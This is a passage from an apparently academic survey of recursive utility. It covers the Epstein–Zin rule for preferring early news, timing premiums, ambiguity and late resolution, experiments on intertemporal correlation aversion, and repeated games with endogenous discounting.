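### The Epstein–Zin rule

For Epstein–Zin preferences, the condition reduces to a comparison of two numbers. Suppose first that ρ is positive, and measure lifetime utility by W = U^ρ. The recursion then becomes

Wₜ = (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + βφ⁻¹( E[φ(Wₜ₊₁)] ), with φ(W) = W^(α/ρ),

where φ needs a minus sign if α is negative. Differentiating gives A(W) = (1 − α/ρ)/W, so the condition for preferring early news is

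(1 − α/ρ) × β/(u + βz) ≤ (1 − α/ρ) × 1/z.

Because u is positive, β/(u + βz) is always smaller than 1/z. The inequality therefore holds exactly when 1 − α/ρ is at least zero, which means that α ≤ ρ. If ρ is negative, measuring lifetime utility by −U^ρ leads to the same result. Since relative risk aversion is 1 − α and the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1 − ρ, the agent strictly prefers early news when

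relative risk aversion > 1 / elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

The agent with the logarithmic φ fits this rule if ρ = ½, so that utilities of 1 and 4 come from consuming 1 and 16. It prefers early news because its relative risk aversion, 1, exceeds the reciprocal of its elasticity, ½. Economists often write the rule as γψ > 1, where γ is risk aversion and ψ is the elasticity. *Continuous-Time Heterogeneous Agent Models with Recursive Utility and Preference for Late Resolution* (2026) models savers who prefer late news because γψ is below 1.

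The same comparison determines whether φ is concave, and so whether the agent values temporal hedges. An Epstein–Zin agent who wants such hedges must also like early news. In Stanca's analysis, persistent risk therefore has one effect the agent likes and one it dislikes, because it brings news earlier but weakens the hedge. Other recursive preferences don't have this link; for example, the logarithmic agent who faced the operation has a concave φ but prefers the late toss.

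### How much is early news worth?

The rule gives the direction of the preference but not its strength. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) measures the strength by the *timing premium*, the largest share of consumption, now and at every later date, that an agent would give up to have all uncertainty about its consumption resolved next period. If U is the agent's utility when the uncertainty is resolved gradually and U\* is its utility when it is all resolved next period, the premium is 1 − U/U\*.

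When the elasticity is 1 and the volatility of growth is constant, one can calculate the premium by hand. Suppose first that monthly shocks to log consumption growth are independent and have variance σ². If news arrives gradually, the agent subtracts a penalty for each month's shock, proportional to σ², and discounts it by one more factor of β for each month of delay. If all the news arrives next month, the agent instead faces one large gamble on discounted future growth. Distant shocks are already smaller in this gamble, and because the penalty depends on the variance, each discount factor enters squared. Early resolution therefore divides the total penalty by 1 + β, which almost halves it when β is 0.998. The timing premium is

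1 − exp[ −½(γ − 1) × K × β²σ²/(1 − β²) ],

where γ is relative risk aversion and K = 1 for independent shocks.

Persistent growth increases K because each shock then affects consumption growth for many months. In Bansal and Yaron's long-run risk model, K is 4.66. With their monthly σ of 0.78 percent and γ = 10, the premium is 27 percent, compared with 6.6 percent if K were 1.

For other elasticities, Epstein and colleagues calculate the premium numerically. They also apply the method to models of rare economic disasters by Robert Barro and Jessica Wachter:

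| Consumption growth | Relative risk aversion | Elasticity | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 2 | 0.2 | −0.9% |
| Independent shocks | 10 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Independent shocks | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Disasters with a fixed probability (Barro) | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Disasters with a persistent, changing probability (Wachter) | 3 | 1 | 42% |

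The agent in the first row would give up some consumption to learn later. The investor who would give up 31 percent of consumption to learn early would give up 57 percent to remove the risk completely, so early news is worth more than half as much to this investor as removing the risk.

Epstein and colleagues find such figures implausible and ask why anyone would give up a quarter of their consumption for information they can't use. The thought experiment concerns news about consumption rather than income, so the investor can't respond to it by saving more or changing jobs. Yet the models depend on this preference for early news, because they explain the high return on shares by assuming that investors penalize risks that resolve far in the future more heavily than current ones.

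### Replies to the timing premium

Kreps and Porteus suggested that the preference for early news may reflect planning that the model leaves out. For example, people might use consumption spending to support deeper goals, which they might pursue better if they knew their future spending. Epstein and colleagues accept this in theory but want a concrete account of planning that could justify such a large premium.

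Anxiety can't explain the premium for early news in these models, because recursive utility rules out the changes of mind that anxiety causes. Anxious people dislike a gamble more the longer they have to wait for the result, so they might turn it down a year ahead and accept it the day before. If people think of relief from anxiety when they answer the question, their answers will overstate the kind of premium that these models can have.

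People may also be unable to answer such an artificial question. Epstein and colleagues reply that because the news is useless, respondents don't have to think about how they would adjust their savings, which makes the question easier. They admit that the judgement is subjective, but economists already use similar thought experiments to reject extreme values of risk aversion. Schlag, Thimme and Weber turn to market data instead. They use option prices to classify shares by when their uncertainty resolves, and find that late-resolving shares return over 5 percent a year more than early-resolving ones. This suggests that investors do prefer early news, but not that they would give up 30 percent of their consumption for it.

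Changing the model does not easily remove the premium. The premium is small when the elasticity is close to the inverse of risk aversion, but if risk aversion is high, the elasticity must then be well below 1. With such a low elasticity, the long-run risk model predicts interest rates that are too high or too volatile, and Barro's model wrongly predicts that share prices rise relative to dividends when uncertainty increases. Replacing expected utility at each step with aversion to disappointment makes the premium larger. With independent growth, it is roughly twice as large if people in both models would give up the same amount to avoid one period's risk, and the difference is much greater if they would give up the same amount to avoid lifetime risk.

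In a more modest defence, which Epstein himself has long held, the timing premium is a drawback of separating risk aversion from the taste for smooth consumption. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the size of the premium, which economists who use these preferences had mostly ignored.

### When two sources of ambiguity hedge each other

Ambiguity-averse agents can also care about when they learn the outcome. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* (Strzalecki, 2013) shows that maxmin expected utility is the only model of ambiguity aversion in its framework under which agents are always indifferent to this timing. They are indifferent because they meet the condition from the stationarity test, that discounting a gamble and adding a sure utility has the same effect before and after taking the certainty equivalent.

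This indifference can fail when the agent learns about several sources of uncertainty at different times. In *Ambiguity and the Value of Late Resolution of Uncertainty*, Kochov shows that recursive ambiguity-averse preferences may then favour late resolution, because early news about one source removes the hedge between them. He illustrates the mechanism with urns.

Urns A and B each contain red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A maxmin agent with linear utility considers every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 for each urn and treats the two draws as independent. The agent receives 1 at date 2 if the balls have the same colour. If p and q are the probabilities of red in the two urns, the chance of a match is

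pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The matching bet wins if the colours drawn from A and B are the same. If the agent learns both colours at date 2, the worst case is p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, or the reverse, and the bet is worth 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A bet on red from a single urn is worth only 0.40. The matching bet is worth more because it can win with either colour from B, depending on the colour from A, and a mixture in B that makes red less likely makes black more likely.

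Suppose someone announces the colour drawn from A at date 1. If it is red, the agent needs a red ball from B and fears B contains mostly black balls. If it is black, the agent needs a black ball and fears B contains mostly red ones. The bet is worth 0.40 after either announcement, so an agent who works backwards values it at 0.40 from the start. The early announcement removes the hedge, so the agent would give up a sixth of the prize to hear both colours together at date 2.

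This agent anticipates how it will judge the bet at date 1 and does not change its plans, unlike the maxmin agent who chose bets on the four-colour urn and later wanted to swap them. It prefers late resolution of urn A only because urn B resolves late. Learning both colours at date 1 would be just as good as learning both at date 2, because maxmin agents are indifferent when all the news is moved earlier or later together.

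The order of the news can matter even if only one source is ambiguous. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, consider a bet that pays on heads and red, or on tails and black. If the agent learns the colour first, the fair coin always leaves an even chance of winning. If the coin lands first, the agent is left with an ordinary bet on an ambiguous colour. With the same probabilities as before, and a prize of 1, the two bets have these values:

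| Order of the news | Matching colours from urns A and B | Urn A and a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Urn A first | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Urn B or the coin first | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the coin bet, learning the ambiguous outcome first does no harm because the coin can still hedge it, but learning the coin's result first removes the hedge.

In most theories of ambiguity, the coin lands last, so the bet is free of ambiguity. Monet and Vergopoulos develop a Choquet model in which the coin lands first, which makes the agent look more ambiguity averse. They consider both orders equally plausible and note that many experiments give no information about which one applies. The order matters for a common payment method, in which the experimenter picks one of a participant's choices at random and pays only for that one. Participants might hedge across questions, which would hide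 their ambiguity aversion, but they gain nothing from hedging if they think of the random pick as coming first.

Kochov proposes a test that doesn't require different announcement dates. In a special case, his timing problem is equivalent to one without time, in which people choose among composite bets on two urns. In the example above, someone who prefers the matching bet to a bet on one urn values the hedge that an early announcement would remove. The results would need careful interpretation, because participants who think about the urns one after the other may see no hedge, even if the experimenter draws both balls at once.

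### Three properties that conflict

A model of choice over time would ideally have three properties. *Time consistency*, or dynamic consistency, means the agent sticks to its plans as news arrives. *Separation* means one can change the agent's risk aversion without changing its taste for smoothing consumption. *Timing indifference* means the agent does not care when it receives news about its consumption if it cannot act on that news.

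None of the standard models has all of these properties:

| Preferences | Time consistency | Separation | Timing indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected utility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epstein–Zin | Yes | In part | Only in the standard case α = ρ |
| Selden–Stux | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

For recursive utility, the conflict follows from the condition on A. An agent who is indifferent to timing must have βA(u + βz) = A(z) for every u and z. If we fix z and vary u, the right side stays the same, so A must be constant. Then βA = A, so A must be zero if β is below 1. This makes φ linear and reduces the model to discounted expected utility, where risk aversion and the taste for smoothing are the same thing. Kreps and Porteus had already proved that timing indifference turns their model into expected utility. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes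 Towards the Timing of the Resolution*, studied the implications of timing preferences more generally.

Epstein–Zin preferences only partly separate risk aversion from the taste for early news, because the risk aversion parameter α affects both. Kubler and colleagues point out that if a higher α leads an agent to save more, one can't tell which of the two attitudes is responsible.

Larry Selden and Ivar Stux avoided this problem in 1978 with their date-by-date model, which uses one function to calculate the certainty equivalent of consumption at each date and another, u, for smoothing over time.

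The drawback is that the agent may not follow its plans. Suppose that u is the square root of consumption, there is no discounting, and the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the square root of the product of its two outcomes. If a coin toss at date 1 lands tails, the agent consumes 1 at date 1 and 16 at date 2. If it lands heads, the agent can choose between consuming 16 and then 1, or 1 and then 9.

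| Choice after heads | Value before the toss | Value after heads |
|---|---|---|
| 16, then 1 | √4 + √4 = 4.00 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 1, then 9 | √1 + √12 = 4.46 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to take 1 and then 9. After heads, it wants to switch to 16 and then 1. It chose the original plan because consuming 9 at date 2 combined well with the 16 it would have had after tails, but that combination no longer matters once tails is impossible.

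### When returns reconcile the three

Kubler and colleagues show that the agent need not change its plans when it faces certain sets of choices. Their agent starts with some wealth and decides at each date how much to consume and how to invest the rest in one-period assets. Both of the agent's functions are power functions or logarithms, as is usual in finance. Its demands are time consistent if and only if, at each date, the certainty equivalent return on its best portfolio is the same whatever has happened so far. This condition holds if the return distribution at each date is the same in every branch, as it is when returns are independent and identically distributed. Returns may be risky, and their distribution may change from one date to another.

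This works because, with a power function u, the best share of wealth to consume depends on the certainty equivalent return for the next period, R, but not on wealth itself. An agent with wealth w who consumes c has the equivalent of a certain (w − c)R at the next date. If u is the square root of consumption, β = 0.9, R = 1.05 and the next period is the last, the agent consumes 54 percent of its wealth, whether it has 100 or 200. If R is also the same after good and bad news, the agent follows the same rule in every branch and has no reason to change its plan. The coin example was different because consumption after tails grew sixteenfold, regardless of what the agent could choose after heads.

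Under this condition, Selden–Stux and Epstein–Zin agents with the same risk aversion and elasticity make identical consumption and investment choices. They still value early news differently, but no available investment lets them act on that difference. Their portfolio choices therefore can't show whether people value learning their future consumption early. With independent consumption growth, risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of 1.5, both models also produce the same asset prices, although the timing premium is 9.5 percent in the Epstein–Zin model and zero in the Selden–Stux model.

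The condition is strict because it requires that news about past returns not change the certainty equivalent return on future investments. The long-run risk model does not meet it, because persistent growth makes future prospects depend on what has already happened.

When the condition fails, a *resolute* agent follows its original plan even after its preferences change. A *sophisticated* agent expects this change and chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out. Kubler and colleagues measure the loss from inconsistency as the extra consumption the sophisticated agent would need to be as well off as the resolute one, judged by the agent's preferences at the start.

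They calculate this cost over 60 years, with returns calibrated to US data, in a simple economy that switches between a state with a yearly riskless return of 6.4 percent and one with a return of −4.8 percent. With risk aversion of 10, the cost is at most about 1 percent for elasticities from 0.5 to 0.75. For an elasticity of 1.5, which long-run risk models often use, they report about 4 percent in their introduction and about 7 percent in their detailed results. The lower elasticities may be more realistic, since Crump and colleagues used consumers' own expectations to estimate the elasticity at between 0.5 and 0.8.

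The cost also depends on how much returns vary. In another set of simulations, with 30 periods, an elasticity of 0.5 and risk aversion of 5, the cost reaches about 8 percent when the riskless return varies between −30 and 30 percent. The cost remains very small when the return stays between −10 and 10 percent.

Kubler and colleagues warn against directly comparing the cost of 4 or 7 percent with the timing premium of 30 percent. Their simulations use a simple two-state process for returns, while the timing premium comes from an economy with much more complex risks to consumption. They leave open whether Selden–Stux investors could explain the high return on shares in that economy without being willing to pay for early news.

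## Do people value hedges across time and early information?

In the standard model, people ignore how their payoffs at different dates are correlated and don't care when they learn about consumption they can't change. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with small money payments to students. On average, people dislike correlation over time and lean towards learning early, but many show no clear preference. It is also unclear how much choices about money reveal about preferences over consumption.

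### A direct choice between hedged and correlated payments

In the autumn of 2009, Andersen and colleagues ran an experiment with a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. Each participant chose between lotteries with a large and a small prize, for example 3,850 and 100 kroner. The large prize ranged from 2,000 to 4,500 kroner across participants, roughly 400 to 900 dollars at the time. Every lottery paid on two dates. The first was either immediately or in a month, and the second was between two weeks and a year after the first.

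Option A always gave one large and one small payment. The large one came first with probability p, and the small one came first otherwise. Option B gave two large payments with probability p and two small ones otherwise. Participants chose between A and B at each value of p from 0.1 to 1, rising in steps of 0.1.

The options have the same odds for the first payment, so only the second can make a difference. At the second date, option B gives the large prize and A the small one with probability p, and A gives the large prize and B the small one with probability 1 − p. An agent with discounted expected utility therefore switches from A to B at exactly p = 0.5, whatever its discount factor and period utility. A correlation-averse agent, who prefers one large prize to a gamble between two and none, needs a higher p to switch.

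To measure this aversion, Andersen and colleagues also had participants choose between lotteries paid that day, and between smaller sooner and larger later sums. They fitted a single model to all the choices. In it, r is the curvature of period utility and η is the curvature of the function G applied to lifetime utility, with an η of zero meaning neutrality. They estimated r at 0.35 and η at 0.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval for η of 0.23 to 0.40.

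If we ignore discounting, these values put the switching point between 0.55 and 0.59, depending on the prizes. The typical Dane would differ from a correlation-neutral person only at the step where p is 0.5. Correlation aversion has a larger effect on the value of a gamble. An even chance of 3,850 kroner twice or 100 kroner twice pays 3,950 kroner in total on average. The model implies that people would give up 1,522 kroner to avoid the risk, and correlation aversion accounts for 612 kroner of that amount.

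The estimates depend on the form of the model:

| Model | η | Elasticity of intertemporal substitution | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.32 | 2.85 | 11.4% |
| No correlation aversion allowed | 0 | 1.8 | 7.7% |
| People may misweight probabilities | 0.47 | 2.2 | 9.3% |
| More flexible shape for G | no single value | 1.08 | 1.3% |

Correlation aversion is statistically significant in every model that allows it, but the estimated discount rate varies far more between models. Under the standard model, the estimate is 7.7 percent instead of 11.4 percent, so the same people appear more patient. Without η, period utility u has to account for all of people's caution, so the estimated u is more curved. The extra money people demand for waiting then represents less extra utility, which implies a lower discount rate.

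Allowing for misweighted probabilities increases η for a similar reason. Under the fitted weights, an even chance counts as about 56 percent, which makes a gamble on two large payments more attractive. G must then be more concave to explain why people still avoid the gamble. Adding present bias changed almost nothing because the data showed none.

### Buying payments for different states and dates

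Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2018), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, tested for correlation aversion without assuming a particular form of utility. They gave 103 undergraduates in Singapore 100 tokens to spend in each of 41 rounds, at prices that changed between rounds. The tokens bought four kinds of payment, one for each combination of coin toss (heads or tails) and delay (one week or nine weeks). One randomly chosen round counted, and participants got post-dated cheques worth 22 Singapore dollars on average, including a fixed fee of 12. The coin toss took place at the end of the session, so a preference for learning the outcome early could not affect the choices.

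The *revealed-preference test* checks whether any utility function with a given property could have produced all of a participant's choices. Few people are perfectly consistent, so the test gives each participant an efficiency index. An index of 0.95 means the choices fit the property if we allow the participant to waste up to 5 percent of each budget.

For example, suppose an early payment unit costs 0.8 tokens after heads and 1 after tails, and a late unit costs 1 after heads and 1.25 after tails. A participant buys 50 early units after heads and 48 late units after tails, for 40 + 60 = 100 tokens. Buying the 48 late units after heads instead would give the same odds of each payment and save 12 tokens. A correlation-neutral person who made the first purchase would therefore waste 12 percent of the budget. A correlation-averse person might pay the extra 12 tokens because the cheaper purchase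 leaves nothing after tails.

| Property of the utility function | Participants with an index of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|
| More money is better | 90.3% |
| Impatience, and indifference between the names "heads" and "tails" | 79.6% |
| The same, plus correlation aversion | 75.7% |
| The same, plus a preference for correlation | 26.2% |
| Correlation neutrality | 22.3% |

More than three quarters of participants violate correlation neutrality at this level, and 44 percent still do if we allow them to waste a tenth of their budget. But neutrality is a strict test because it rules out a preference in either direction. It is fairer to compare aversion to correlation with a preference for it, since those two tests are equally strict. Aversion fit better for 68 percent of participants, a preference for correlation fit better for 6 percent, and the two fit equally well for the rest.

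Lanier and colleagues also estimated each participant's risk aversion and taste for smooth payments separately. In the standard model these are the same number, but their correlation across participants was only −0.04.

### Valuing each arrangement on its own

Asking people to choose directly between a hedged and a correlated lottery draws attention to the correlation and may exaggerate their reaction to it. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, therefore asked 256 students in Rotterdam to value each arrangement separately. Each lottery paid 5 or 10 euros with even odds at each of two dates. The two payments could be equal (correlated), one high and one low (hedged), or independent. For each arrangement, participants chose between the lottery and a list of sure sums from 1 to 20 euros, paid today. The point where they switched gives the present certainty equivalent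 C, the sum today that they valued as much as the lottery. One decision counted toward payment, and participants earned 18.80 euros on average.

Rohde and Yu call their measure *model-free* because it uses only these sums and requires no estimate of utility or discounting. It has two parts:

- aversion to positive correlation: [C(independent) − C(correlated)] / C(independent)
- liking for negative correlation: [C(hedged) − C(independent)] / C(independent)

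If a student values the correlated, independent and hedged arrangements at 11, 12 and 13 euros, each part is 8.3 percent. The actual averages were less even:

| Payment dates | Aversion to positive correlation | Liking for negative correlation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today and in 4 weeks | −0.7% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| In 1 and 5 weeks | −2.1% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| In 1 and 24 weeks | 0.8% | 7.1% | 8.0% |

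All the sums differ significantly from zero, so the students were correlation averse on average. Most of the effect comes from students liking the hedge. A rank test, which gives less weight to extreme answers, does find some aversion to positive correlation in the first and third rows.

The gap between the two parts is a problem for any theory in which people maximise the expected value of a utility function U over pairs of payments. In such a theory, the correlated arrangement is worth the average of U(10, 10) and U(5, 5), and the hedged one is worth the average of U(10, 5) and U(5, 10). The independent arrangement is worth the average of all four, which is halfway between the other two values. Anyone who prefers independent to correlated payments must therefore also prefer hedged to independent ones. This holds for any U, so neither a concave G nor a discount factor that depends on consumption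 can explain the gap.

For each pair of dates, however, 58 to 68 percent of students had different attitudes to positive and negative correlation. When Rohde and Yu classified students by their behaviour across all three pairs of dates, only 12 of 251 both disliked positive correlation and liked negative correlation. 55 were neutral towards both, and 48 were correlation averse in one comparison and correlation seeking in the other.

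Some of this is probably noise. A student who mistakenly overvalues the independent arrangement will seem more averse to positive correlation and less fond of negative correlation, because that value enters the two measures with opposite signs. Such mistakes would help explain why the two measures were negatively correlated across students. The sure sums also rose in steps of one euro, so a student whose valuations differed by 50 cents could easily look neutral. The share of students who really are insensitive to correlation may therefore be smaller than the roughly one third that Rohde and Yu report.

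The pattern may also be real, since misweighted probabilities can produce it. Suppose someone treats chances of 25, 50 and 75 percent as if they were 29, 42 and 57 percent, which is typical of many experiments on risk. Rohde and Yu's formulas imply that this person's liking for negative correlation is proportional to 1 − 0.29 − 0.57 = 0.14, and their aversion to positive correlation to 0.29 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.02. Almost all of the effect then comes from the hedge, as it did among the students. This calculation uses the Choquet model with a capacity that distorts known odds, so a model developed for ambiguity may also describe choices under risk. But Andersen and colleagues estimated that the Danes overweighted a 50 percent chance, so this explanation doesn't fit both experiments.

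### Do people add the payments up?

Theories of temporal hedging are about consumption, but these experiments paid money. Someone who can save and borrow freely should care only about the total value of the payments. The hedged lottery gives almost the same total whatever happens, while the correlated one leaves the person richer or poorer. Even someone who maximizes discounted expected utility would prefer the hedge, because uncertain wealth makes consumption at every later date uncertain, so a preference for hedged money doesn't by itself refute that model.

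Such an agent, though, should be close to neutral, because a few hundred dollars hardly change lifetime consumption. Explanations based on a concave G have the same problem. Andersen and colleagues treat the prizes as the participants' only consumption. If the rest of lifetime utility is instead 50 times the utility of the large prize, the same η gives a switching point of 0.501 rather than 0.58. People must therefore have considered the experiment at least partly in isolation from the rest of their finances, which economists call *narrow bracketing*.

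But people who consider the experiment in isolation may still add up its two payments and see the Danish choice as one between 3,950 kroner for certain and a gamble on 7,700 or 200. With the risk aversion that the estimates imply for a lottery paid at a single date (0.56), they would switch to the gamble only when the chance of winning 7,700 reached 0.68. Ordinary risk aversion over the total would therefore more than explain the demand for the hedge, without any special attitude to correlation over time.

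Some evidence suggests that people add payments up. Rohde and Yu's students valued two certain payments of 7.50 euros at less than 15 euros today. If they had planned to spend each payment when it arrived, and had the same curvature of period utility as the Danes, spreading the money out would have made it worth almost 22 euros. In Singapore, about half the participants left out at least one kind of payment in every round. They also moved nearly seven times as much spending to the early payment after heads when the late payment after heads became more expensive as when the early payment after tails did. They seem to have treated money at the two dates as close substitutes, while trying to balance money between heads and tails.

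Adding up can't be the whole explanation. If the Rotterdam students only added up the payments, they would value the hedged lottery, which always pays 15 euros in total, about as much as two certain payments of 7.50. But they valued the certain payments 9 to 27 percent above the independent lottery, depending on the dates, and the hedged lottery only 6 to 9 percent above it. The Danes' estimated switching point, at most 0.59, is also lower than full adding up would predict.

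The experimenters defend their use of money in different ways. Andersen and colleagues assume that participants lack access to perfect capital markets. Lanier and colleagues cite Halevy's review of evidence that people tend to spend modest gains soon after receiving them. Rohde and Yu found similar results when the payments were 23 weeks apart, and they think people are less likely to treat payments that far apart as interchangeable. These arguments give some reason to doubt that participants would use saving or borrowing to shift the money between dates, but participants could still add the two payments in their heads, however far apart they are.

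### Early news about time that nobody can save

Money causes similar problems in experiments on early news. *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?* reports that most participants preferred early resolution and that their relative risk aversion exceeded the inverse of their elasticity of substitution, which is the Epstein–Zin condition for that preference. But early news about money is useful for planning, so people with standard preferences would want it too.

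Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, avoided the problem by using time as the reward. Their 61 participants in Berlin, mostly undergraduates, came to the laboratory three times, with the second session one week after the first and the third four weeks after the second. In each of the last two sessions, participants spent 90 minutes watching YouTube and doing a deliberately dull task of moving sliders on a screen. Their choices determined how much time they spent on each. Their pay, about 47 euros on average, didn't depend on these choices, and they couldn't save YouTube time for later.

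In every choice about timing, a coin toss decided whether a participant would watch YouTube for 5 or 85 minutes in the third session. With early resolution, the toss came at the end of the first session, and the participant watched for 50 minutes in the second. With late resolution, the toss came at the start of the third session, and the YouTube time in the second session varied from choice to choice. Someone who switched to late resolution when it offered about 54 minutes in the second session would give up nearly 4 minutes out of an expected 95 for early resolution, a timing premium of 4 percent.

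The average premium was 4.5 percent, but the median was zero. About 59 percent of participants had premiums below 2 percent and were roughly indifferent, 26 percent had premiums between 2 and 10 percent, and 15 percent had larger ones. Two participants would have given up more than a third of their time, and nobody had a strong preference for late news. The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports an average of around 5 percent.

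Meissner and Pfeiffer's comparison of this average with the premiums of more than 20 percent in many asset-pricing models is misleading, because those premiums are for lifelong, persistent risks and the experiment involved one coin toss. An Epstein–Zin agent with relative risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of 1.5 has a premium of 31 percent in the long-run risk model. In this experiment, the same agent would give up only 4.2 percent if laboratory time were its only consumption and it did not discount. The measured average is therefore about what the asset-pricing parameters predict, though the median of zero fits them much less well.

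A better test of recursive utility is whether it predicts who wants early news. Meissner and Pfeiffer used other choices about work and YouTube time to estimate each participant's discount factor, risk aversion and taste for smoothing, then calculated the timing premium these imply. If the theory were right and the estimates free of error, the measured premium would rise by 1 point for each 1-point rise in the predicted premium. Instead, it fell by 0.18 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The published version reports a negative correlation. Errors in estimates based on a few dozen choices per person would pull the relationship towards zero, but would not normally make it negative.

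Rohde and Yu also varied when students learned their results. Half learned all results at the end of the session, and the other half learned them only as payments arrived. A student who likes early news should find independent payments less attractive when results arrive with the payments, because the later payment stays uncertain for longer. Rohde and Yu found no such effect, but each student experienced only one procedure, so the timing may not have stood out to them.

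### Partial news when the odds are unknown

People may care less about whether news comes early or late than about whether it comes all at once. In *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, Zarate-Pina (2021) compared the two attitudes in an online experiment with 121 students in London. The students could win 15 pounds if a ball drawn from an urn had a winning number. They could learn the result right after making their choices, 30 minutes later, or gradually, by first learning whether the number of a drawn ball was above a threshold and then learning the final result half an hour later. Everyone had to stay for the full time, so no one could leave sooner by choosing early news.

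Sixty students knew the odds, while for the other 61 the urn held 100 balls numbered from 1 to 100 and another 100 whose numbers nobody knew. To test how strong the preferences were, Zarate-Pina repeated each choice with the prize raised to 15.50 pounds for one option, then for the other. A preference counted as strict only if the student kept the same option each time.

Between 70 and 85 percent of students chose early over late news, but only 11 to 27 percent had a strict preference, depending on the odds of winning. Between 32 and 61 percent had a strict preference for or against gradual news. When students knew the odds, their attitudes to gradual news hardly depended on the chance of winning. When they didn't know the odds, about a third preferred early to gradual news if winning was unlikely, and about 80 percent did if it was likely.

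This pattern conflicts with maxmin expected utility, under which gradual news should always be unwelcome. In one lottery, the winning numbers were 1 to 24 and 46 to 71, and the threshold was 45. A student who fears that all the unknown balls are losers puts the chance of winning at 50 in 200, or 25 percent. If the student learns that the number is at most 45, the worst case is that all the unknown balls are losers below the threshold, which leaves 24 winners among 145 balls, or 17 percent. If the number is above 45, the worst case is 26 winners among 155 balls, also 17 percent. The student becomes more pessimistic either way, just as early news about one urn lowered the value of the bet on matching colours.

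Only 3 of the 61 students behaved as maxmin requires, and only 5 fitted the Choquet model. These counts may understate how well the theories fit, because one careless answer in the 16 comparisons with gradual news was enough to fail. The way attitudes changed with the odds of winning is stronger evidence, since carelessness would not produce a trend. Ambiguity aversion showed a similar trend in a separate task, but the students who were ambiguity averse there were not significantly more likely to reject gradual news. Preferences between early and late news may have been weak partly because the wait for the 15 pounds was only half an hour.

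### Ambiguity aversion or a changing discount factor?

None of these experiments separates ambiguity aversion from endogenous discounting. In the experiments on correlation, participants knew the odds, so ambiguity can't explain why they valued hedges unless they distrusted the experimenters. Zarate-Pina varied ambiguity, but each lottery had a single prize, so participants couldn't hedge across dates.

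The Danish results do suggest that endogenous discounting is not the main reason for correlation aversion under known odds. If the discount factor is b(L) after a large first payment and b(S) after a small one, an agent with expected utility switches to the correlated lottery when

p/(1 − p) = b(S)/b(L).

To switch at 0.58, the agent would have to put 38 percent more weight on the future after receiving 100 kroner than after receiving 3,850. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the agent would switch at 0.51. Rohde and Yu also find that attitudes to positive and negative correlation differ, which counts against this explanation to the extent that the difference isn't noise.

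Kochov's comparison of tax refunds, which varies only the order of the payoffs, could separate the two causes for stationary agents. It needs unknown odds and at least four payment dates, two for each block of payoffs, but the experiments on correlation used only two dates. The gain from reversing the order is small, so it would also be hard to detect with one-euro steps like those in Rotterdam, which were 7 to 10 percent of the lotteries' value to the students.

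## What changes when people with these preferences interact repeatedly?

In a *repeated game*, the same players choose from the same actions in every period, and each can respond to what the others did earlier. A player may therefore accept a bad period now in return for a good one later. Each player has a *security level*, the lifetime utility they can guarantee however the others behave, and nobody will stick to an agreement that at some point offers them less. The *folk theorem* is close to a converse, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any agreement that keeps everyone above their security level. An agreement is sustained if nobody ever gains by deviating, even when it requires them to punish someone else. As Benoît and Krishna (1996) put it, such theorems typically leave the set of equilibrium outcomes essentially unrestricted.

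When players have standard preferences and a common discount factor, repetition helps them enforce agreements but doesn't expand the set of lifetime utilities they can reach. They can match the utilities from any elaborate plan by picking an outcome at random once and repeating it forever. Kochov and Song show that this changes when players care about correlation over time, or when their discount factors depend on how well they are doing.

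### Two gains from varying outcomes over time

In the prisoners' dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they have the same Uzawa–Epstein preferences, with a discount factor that falls as their outcome improves:

| A player's outcome | Utility in that period | Discount factor | Value if repeated forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 0.90 | 10 |
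| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.92 | 5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | −0.1 | 0.95 | −2 |

The security level is 0, because a player who always defects never gets less than 0, and an opponent who always defects can prevent the player from getting more. The players could agree on any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss decides who defects forever while the other cooperates | 4 | 4 |
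| Both always cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| A fresh toss each period decides who defects | 6 | 6 |
| They take turns defecting, starting with player 1 | 6.28 | 5.86 |

Cooperation beats the single toss, and with a constant discount factor and the same values for the constant outcomes, it would also beat the other two arrangements on average. Here, though, fresh tosses are better than cooperation for both players. They give an average utility of 0.45 per period and an average discount factor of 0.925, so they are worth 0.45/(1 − 0.925) = 6. The gain of 2 over the single toss is the value of hedging to these players, who are correlation averse.

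Taking turns raises the total further, from 12 to 12.14, because the players' patience differs after each round. Just after defecting, player 1 puts a weight of 0.90 on the future, while player 2 puts a weight of 0.95 on it, so the next good outcome is worth more to player 2. Taking turns always gives that outcome to player 2, while a new toss would do so only half the time. In *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, Kochov and Song compare this to a loan, in which an impatient player borrows from a more patient one and repays later. The players start out identical, but the game creates the differences in patience that make the loan worthwhile.

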